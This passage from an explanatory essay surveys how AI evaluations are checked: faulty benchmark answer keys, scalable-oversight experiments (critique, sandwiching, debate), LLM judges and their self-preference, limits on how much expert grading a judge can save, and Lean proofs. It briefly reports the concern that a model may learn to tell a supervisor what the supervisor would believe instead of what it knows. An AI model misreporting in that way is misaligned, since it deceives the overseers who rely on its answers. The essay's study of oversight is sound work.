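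Correcting the faults separated two models that had been tied but otherwise left the order of the seven unchanged. It did change the gaps between them. GPT-5.2's deficit to Gemini 3 Pro, for example, fell from 7.1 points to 4.9. The corrected scores may still be too high, because the search for errors relied partly on cases where models disagreed with the answer key. If a model makes the same mistake as the question's author, its answer matches the key and doesn't reveal the error.

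Some corrections are also open to argument. One question was about speeding up a language model by having a second model draft the text, which the main model then accepts or rejects piece by piece. It asked what share of the draft the main model should accept if the two models are identical. The original answer was less than 100%, because computer chips do the two models' calculations slightly differently. The experts changed it to exactly 100%, which is correct in theory, but an engineer who ran the test might well see a slightly lower figure.

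The original reviewers mainly lacked time. With more hours per question they would have caught many of the errors, but more time won't settle all of the 689 uncertain questions, because some depend on unstated assumptions or on points that experts still dispute. Zhai and colleagues labelled each of the 689 with the kind of specialist it needs. Among the mathematics questions that did not pass the first check, the reviewers judged 37% of the answers wrong, while in engineering and the humanities they left most answers undecided. Zhai and colleagues were deliberately cautious in subjects where correctness is hard to establish, so the 689 questions reflect that policy as well as the limits of what experts know.

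### FrontierMath and the top of the scale

In June 2026, Epoch AI published a revised version of FrontierMath, its benchmark of exceptionally hard mathematics problems, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. The share of wrong answers may be lower than 42%, because a problem's wording can be faulty even if its answer is right. Still, the error rate is very high for mathematics, which should be the easiest subject for an answer key because a proof can settle what the answer is.

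A faulty key does the most harm when models are nearly perfect. Suppose the key is wrong on 10% of the questions. A model that gives the true answer every time will score 90%, because it loses the mark on each faulty question. More generally, if a model is right on a share *a* of the sound questions and gives the key's wrong answer on a share *m* of the faulty ones, it scores

0.9*a* + 0.1*m*

| Model | Right on sound questions | Repeats the key's error on faulty questions | Score |
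|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 0% | 88.2% |
| B | 96% | 0% | 86.4% |
| B, if it shares some of the key's errors | 96% | 30% | 89.4% |

Model B outscores the better model if it repeats the answer key's error on more than 18% of the faulty questions. It could repeat these errors because the answer key leaked into its training text, or because it learned a popular misconception from the same sources as the question's author.

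A model can score above 90% on this test only by repeating some of the key's errors. If two models score 93% and 91%, the first must have repeated at least 30% of those errors and the second at least 10%, even if both answered every sound question correctly. The first model may lead only because it repeated more of the errors. For a two-point lead between nearly perfect models to be safe against every possible pattern of such errors, the key would have to be wrong on less than about 2% of the questions. The test would also need enough questions to rule out luck, since a single answer on a 43-problem test is worth 2.3 points.

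When a model loses a mark, someone has to decide whether the model or the test was wrong, and that takes experts again. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), doctoral students in physics examined 250 answers that automatic graders had rejected on four physics benchmarks. They decided in each case whether the fault lay with the model, the grader, or the benchmark itself. Two students reviewed 196 of the cases and agreed on 140, or about 71%. (This is close to the rates for GDPval and the research reports only by coincidence, since these students had three options and were judging faults, not preferences.)

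In 53 of the 56 disagreements, the students differed over whether the benchmark was at fault. One blamed the benchmark, while the other blamed the grader (34 cases) or the model (19 cases). The students could skip questions outside their expertise, and they could see the official solution and an AI-written preliminary review. They might have agreed less without that review, which could have steered both towards the same verdict. A third review resolved every disagreement, but a two-to-one vote on whether a physics problem is sound is weaker evidence than a shared derivation. The paper concludes that models have nearly reached the maximum score on leading physics benchmarks. A growing share of the remaining lost marks will therefore need this kind of investigation.

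### Research that few people can check

A mathematical manuscript can be harder to check than a test question, which has a short answer. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model that was not yet public. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the other results could contain errors. Checking those takes a mathematician who knows the field and is willing to read the whole argument.

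If 200 of the manuscripts needed a human reader and a specialist took two weeks over each, the work would take one person 400 weeks, or nearly eight years. These numbers are only illustrative, and many people could share the work. But a number theorist can't take over a geometry manuscript, and the specialists who could read it have their own research to do. For most of the manuscripts, reviewers probably lack time more than knowledge, so it would help to pay them or to start with the most important results, though paying would help much less in a field with only a handful of specialists.

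Better manuscripts also take longer to check. A reader who finds a fatal gap on page three can stop there, but one who finds nothing has to read to the end. If a model's early drafts usually fail in the first few pages and its later ones don't, experts will need far more time to check the same number of manuscripts, even though fewer are wrong.

Experts can still catch faults in research done by AI when they know the problem first-hand. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning studies. The agents did all the engineering and produced a paper on each question. The researchers behind the original studies rejected both papers. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the results were similar.

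Two papers are far too few to estimate how often such agents fail, and researchers may judge a rival attempt at their own question too harshly. But the authors seem to have had enough knowledge and time to check the agents' work. They had already done the research themselves, so they knew what a sound answer required and could judge another attempt without first learning the subject.

This kind of test is hard to repeat on a large scale. Once the original study is public, a model may find its results or learn them in training, so each new test needs another unpublished study. Paying for more graders would not help much, because the people best prepared to judge the agents' work are the few who did the study.

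## 2022 to 2026: AI systems help to check the answers

Few people can find the gap in a specialist's argument, but more could confirm it once someone had pointed it out. Since 2022, researchers have tested whether AI systems can point out such gaps, and evaluators have increasingly used them to grade answers as well.

### Written criticism

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI asked paid labellers to list every fault they could find in a summary. Each summary covered one aspect of a text of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. Some labellers worked alone, while others saw eight criticisms from a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The summaries came from the same model or from people, some of whom had planted a fault that was hard to spot.

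With AI help, labellers listed about 50% more faults and took hardly any longer. They found the planted fault 45% of the time instead of 27%, so they still missed more than half. To check whether labellers were accepting bad criticisms, the people who had planted the faults reviewed the lists. They judged 71% of the criticisms valid from labellers with help and 73% from labellers without it, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest.

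These labellers had the original text but were told to read no more of it than necessary. The criticisms mainly reduced how much they had to read, which would have helped the hurried evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment more than a patient who doesn't know pharmacology. Saunders and colleagues also found that a model could sometimes recognise a poor answer but not explain what was wrong with it, and there was no clear sign that this gap was smaller in larger models.

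### Working with an unreliable assistant

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested people who lacked the knowledge to check a model's answers themselves. In its design, called sandwiching, the model knows more than the participants but less than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers out of the model, and the researchers use the experts' answers only at the end, to score the results.

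One group answered exam questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Another had five minutes to answer each question about a story of about 5,000 words. They could question a chatbot from Anthropic freely but couldn't search the web.

| | Exam questions | Questions about a story |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of the methods tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
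| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and the model did better together because each made up for some of the other's weaknesses. Participants learned to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They asked for definitions before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer wouldn't bias them. Some put each option to the model as a separate true-or-false question in a fresh chat, to see whether its answers contradicted each other.

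Participants could not always tell when this had worked. On 84 of the exam questions, the group's combined vote had the maximum possible confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible-sounding false claims because they had no way to check them.

The gains come from only four people per test. Each group had five, but Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each who had beaten the model without help. The design needs people who know less than the model, but these exclusions also removed the people a bad assistant could have misled the most. Participants learned the right answer after each question, which let them discover which tactics worked. Users with real questions usually don't get this feedback.

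Researchers still use the design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), people without much programming knowledge describe software in ordinary language, a model builds it, and an expert judges only the result.

### Two models argue

An AI assistant working alone may argue well for a wrong answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of adding an opponent. Two copies of a model with access to a science-fiction story argued over three rounds for opposite answers to a question about it. Software marked whether their quotations from the story were genuine. A judge who could not read the story then chose between the answers. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

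| | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments each time and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. AI judges became less accurate when they heard from a single adviser, much as Wen and colleagues' evaluators did after the model they were checking was trained on approval. The judges became more accurate in debates, because persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than it helped their opponent.

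The judges had two advantages that people with expert questions often lack. One of the two answers was always right, and genuine quotations from the story could show which one. Later in 2024, Kenton and colleagues extended the experiment to mathematics, programming and logic, where there was no hidden text to quote. Debate still worked better than a single adviser, but it did not consistently work better than having the judge, a weaker model, answer without help.

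A debate would probably have helped the woman who asked about methotrexate. The model defending the warning could have quoted the NHS guidance, and she could have opened the page to check the quotation. For a question without published guidance, she would have had to decide which of two pharmacological arguments was better.

### Leaving the verdict to a model

An *LLM judge* replaces the human grader. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes a judge that compares two answers and another that scores a single answer. Comparing every pair of models becomes impractical as the number of models grows, since 10 models make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950. Single scores avoid this problem, but they may miss small differences between answers and can shift when a newer model replaces the judge.

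AI judges offer continuity as well as lower cost. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts grade models on executives' decisions, considers people the best judges of open-ended work, but acknowledges that adding later models gets harder as its organisers lose access to the original experts. A saved copy of an AI judge remains available as long as someone can run it.

A rubric can give the judge knowledge that the model under test doesn't have, as the physician-written rubrics in HealthBench did. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics that no expert had to write. A language model read published papers, turned each into a research goal, and listed ten things a good plan for that goal should contain. A second model then learned to write plans, while an unchanged copy of it graded them with the list. The copy was no more capable than the model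 in training, but only the copy had the list.

Machine learning experts spent 225 hours checking the results. They approved 84% of the rubrics and preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the goals. This is good evidence that the grader rewarded qualities that experts value, though it may also have rewarded some that they dislike. In early trials, the plans grew much longer because rubrics and AI judges both tend to reward length, so Goel and colleagues had to impose a length limit.

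AI judges are less reliable when an answer must be entirely correct. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tested AI graders that had a reference solution to each competition problem. Human graders had failed about one in seven of the proofs that the AI graders passed under the strictest rule. The results don't cover proofs without a reference solution, which research proofs usually lack.

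More information can also make a judge worse. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) used 120 sessions from tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, that two people had labeled. When the strongest AI judge received the policy that the agents had to follow, its score on one of three criteria fell from about 0.74 to 0.58. It became stricter without getting better at telling good sessions from bad. The policy hardly affected a weaker judge. A correction for one judge's leniency could therefore be wrong for its successor, or for the same judge with a different prompt.

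### Judging one's own answers

In September, Arena (2026) reported that AI judges choose their own answers 70% more often than people choose those answers. For example, if people chose a model's answers in 40% of contests, the model would choose them in 68% when acting as judge. That would turn a deficit of 70 rating points into a lead of 131.

Some of that difference may be justified, since a model might prefer its own answer because it is correct in a way that voters overlooked. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier studies had trouble separating bias from real quality because they relied mainly on subjective tasks. Arena's comparison with votes can't separate them either.

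Judges can also appear to favor their own answers because the questions are hard. A model that can't solve a problem will often accept wrong answers to it, including its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compared how often judges wrongly chose their own answer with how often they wrongly chose another model's. Across 37,448 queries, only 51% of the initial findings of self-preference remained statistically significant. The others may have been ordinary mistakes on hard questions, although the test could have missed a weaker bias.

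Using another company's model as the judge prevents a model from grading itself, but the judge may have learned the same misconception from the same websites. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) cites a study in which oversight became less effective as the judge and the judged model became more similar. If both models have learned the false claim that a short course of trimethoprim is safe with methotrexate, the judge will approve a dangerous answer that repeats it.

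Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. By a standard formula, *n* equally reliable judges whose errors have an average correlation of *c* carry as much information as

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

independent judges. With *c* at 0.5, ten judges are worth 1.8 and a thousand are worth 2.0. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studies this problem and offers corrections that need about 100 trusted labels. Its main panel consisted of ten judges built from five small models, and the only shared weakness it examined in depth was a preference for answers in a certain position. The numbers may therefore be different for leading models that share a false belief.

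### How many expert grades a judge can save

When a judge shares a model's errors, it can even rank that model above a better one. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove this in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* for a judge that marks answers to yes-or-no questions by comparing them with its own. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions. Model A is right on the same 80 and 5 more, and model B is right on the same 80 and 15 more. Model A shares 15 of the judge's errors and model B shares only 5, so the judge gives A 95 points and B 85, although A has 85 correct answers and B has 95.

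| | True score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85 | 95 |
| Model B | 95 | 85 |

The judge agrees with A on the 80 questions and on the 15 that it and A both get wrong. It agrees with B on the 80 and only 5 others, so B scores lower for knowing more. Real models' answers don't overlap so neatly. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama-3-70B, which was 79% accurate on MMLU, to grade ten leading models, it ranked them in the wrong order, but not in full reverse.

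Expert grades on a small sample can correct the judge's average. Suppose the judge approves 88% of 10,000 answers. Experts and the judge both grade another 200, and the judge approves 87% while the experts approve 80%. The judge's approval rate is seven points too high on that sample, so the corrected estimate for the model is 88 − 7, or 81%.

This removes the bias, but the correction rests on only 200 answers and is itself uncertain. How much the judge helps depends on the correlation *ρ* between its verdicts and the true ones. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge and the best possible correction, each expert grade is worth at most

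1/(1 − *ρ*²)

grades without the judge. In the next table, a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. All three judges agree with the truth 90% of the time.

| What the judge gets wrong | Value of 200 expert grades |
|---|---|
| Rejects 100 right answers but catches every wrong one | 360 |
| Rejects 50 right answers and accepts 50 wrong ones | 249 |
| Approves everything | 200 |

The third judge saves the experts no work, although its agreement rate is as high as the others'. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right, *ρ*² can't exceed one half. Combined with the judge's grades, the 200 expert grades then give an estimate at most as precise as 400 expert grades alone would, so the judge can save at most half of the experts' work.

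The proof assumes that experts grade a random sample and that the correction leaves no bias. In tests on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, the saving with yes-or-no verdicts stayed below the limit, often far below it, except in one case where a leading model judged a far weaker one.

The limit is looser when checking is easier than answering. If the judge makes only a tenth as many mistakes as the model, one expert grade with the judge's help could be worth up to 20 without it. A rubric or a reference solution can give the judge this advantage, but someone has to supply it. The same mathematics applies to crowd workers. If their majority verdict is right less often than the model, their grades can't save more than half of the experts' work, however many workers there are.

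### Predicting the votes

Most LLM judges are meant to pick the better answer. In July, Arena (2026) launched AutoEval, which gives new models a calibrated rating while human votes accumulate. This helps developers who want a result on the day of release.

A perfect forecast of the votes would still rank answers no better than the voters do. On the question about methotrexate, it would give the right answer 48% of the votes and rank the dangerous one first. If people later voted as predicted, that would confirm the forecast but add no evidence about the drugs. The error would show up only in grades from people who can recognise it.

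The same problem arises when developers train a model to answer a supervisor's questions. According to *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Christiano and colleagues argued in 2021 that the model may learn to report what the supervisor would believe instead of what it knows. As long as the supervisor's beliefs are correct in the training examples, the two kinds of answer are identical, so the examples can't show which one the model has learned.

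### Ruling on one error at a time

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* describes a method in which models write the questions, answer them and look for errors, so people only have to settle disputes. Marro and colleagues tested it in mathematics.

1. One model writes a question and its own answer. The other models try to show that the question is faulty or the answer wrong. If any of them succeeds, the question is dropped.
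2. Each of the other models answers the remaining questions.
3. The question's author accepts an answer or names a specific fault, with evidence such as a counterexample. The two models can then argue about it.
4. Models not involved in the dispute vote on the claim. If they are not unanimous, a person decides whether that claim is right.
5. A Bradley-Terry fit converts the results into ratings.

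The fit gives each model one rating *β* for answering and another, *α*, for writing hard questions and finding errors. With *δ* for how much harder a question is than its author's usual ones, the chance that an answer survives is

1/(1 + e^(−(*β* − *α* − *δ*)))

If *β* is 2, *α* is 0.5 and *δ* is 0.5, that is about 73%. Marro and colleagues considered rating question-writing and error-finding separately, but the results can't support separate ratings. The record looks the same whether an answer survives because the question was easy or because the critic missed an error.

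If a person correctly upholds a claim of error, the answer is wrong, but an answer that survives may still contain errors that these critics and adjudicators missed. An answer also loses if it leaves out so much that nobody can check it in reasonable time, even though its conclusion may be right.

The trial used eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, which gave 352 questions and 2,464 possible answers by other models. People with master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science spent about 90 hours on the disputes. Ratings fitted to part of the data correctly predicted 92% of the remaining results, while always predicting the more common result was correct for 65%. The models' ratings for answering questions had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with scores on three mathematics competitions.

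Those correlations are encouraging, but they include easy comparisons, since any sensible test would put GPT-3.5 far behind GPT-5.2. Developers most want to know the order of models that are close together, as the four strongest were. The competitions also have answer keys that people can verify, so agreement with them doesn't show that the method still works when nobody can verify the answers.

When Marro and colleagues replaced the human adjudicators with single models, the ranking hardly changed, even with GPT-3.5. This supports the idea that ruling on one claim takes much less ability than solving the problem. But the human adjudicators could use language models, which may have brought their verdicts closer to the models'.

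Marro and colleagues also looked for errors that the critics had missed. If two surviving answers to the same question contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. GPT-5.4 found such contradictions in 160 of 3,779 pairs, or 4.2%. The rate was 14% to 18% for pairs that included GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of leading models. Marro and colleagues take the lower rate among leading models as a sign that fewer errors escape as models improve. They may be right, but two leading models that make the same mistake don't contradict each other, so this check would miss the same errors as a panel of similar models.

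A worse model could still rank first if critics missed a larger share of its errors than of a better model's, as can happen with human raters. But stronger critics can recheck the old answers later, which isn't possible with a leaderboard of past votes.

### Proofs that a computer checks

For some mathematics, passing the check does show that the argument is right. Lean is a programming language in which people and models can write a theorem and its proof so precisely that software can check every step. A small program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms and the rules of logic. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof, how long it is or whether anyone understands it. Lean can also list the assumptions a proof uses, which exposes any gap the author filled with a placeholder.

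Lean can't check whether the formal statement is the one that the mathematician meant. The twin prime conjecture states that for every number *N* there is a larger number *p* such that *p* and *p* + 2 are both prime, as 11 and 13 are. Someone might write instead that for every *N* there is a *p* such that, if *p* is larger than *N*, then *p* and *p* + 2 are both prime. This version is trivial because *p* can equal *N*, and then the condition after "if" isn't met. Lean would correctly accept a very short proof of this version, but the proof would not help to settle the conjecture.

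Other slips come from Lean's conventions. Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, because the result must also be a natural number. A familiar-looking formula may therefore mean something different in Lean.

Such slips matter more when a model writes both the statement and the proof, because a mistaken statement is often easier to prove. Suppose 50 of 1,000 statements contain mistakes that make them easy to prove. If the model can prove 90% of those but only 10% of the correct statements, Lean will accept 45 proofs of mistaken statements and 95 of correct ones. Nearly a third of the verified theorems would then differ from the intended ones, even though all the proofs are valid.

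A person therefore still has to read the statement and any definitions it depends on. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, so the manuscripts that come with Lean proofs, among the 722 OpenAI released, are much easier to review. In a new area of research, however, the definitions can be long and hard to judge. Marro and colleagues also regard formal verification as powerful but limited to some domains, since it can't cover tasks specified only informally. For example, no one can yet define good advice for a particular patient as a theorem.

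### Where there is no single error to point to

Even in mathematics, some claims can't be refuted with a single example. A critic can refute the claim that every equation of a certain kind has a solution by finding one equation that has none. But if an answer claims that some equation of that kind has no solution, without specifying which, the critic would have to show that all of them have solutions.

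An AI critic can expose omissions more easily than errors of overall judgement. If a legal memo misses a contrary ruling, the critic can produce the ruling, and a lawyer can decide whether it applies. But a memo can mention every relevant case and still give the wrong ones too much weight. A lawyer would have to think through the whole problem to notice that. The same is true of a research report that slightly exaggerates each of thirty findings, where every sentence may be defensible but the conclusion is much too strong.

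Marro and colleagues leave open whether their method could work for ethics, creative writing or policy analysis. Some policy disputes are about future events, and others are about what people should value. A critic can correct a wrong figure in a housing plan, but can't produce a counterexample to the view that tenants' security matters more than new construction.

Medicine has such questions too. If the woman with arthritis asked whether she should keep taking methotrexate, given her infections and how bad her joints were without it, a critic could check each statement about the drug. But her doctor would still have to weigh the risks against the pain, and she would have to say how much pain she would accept.
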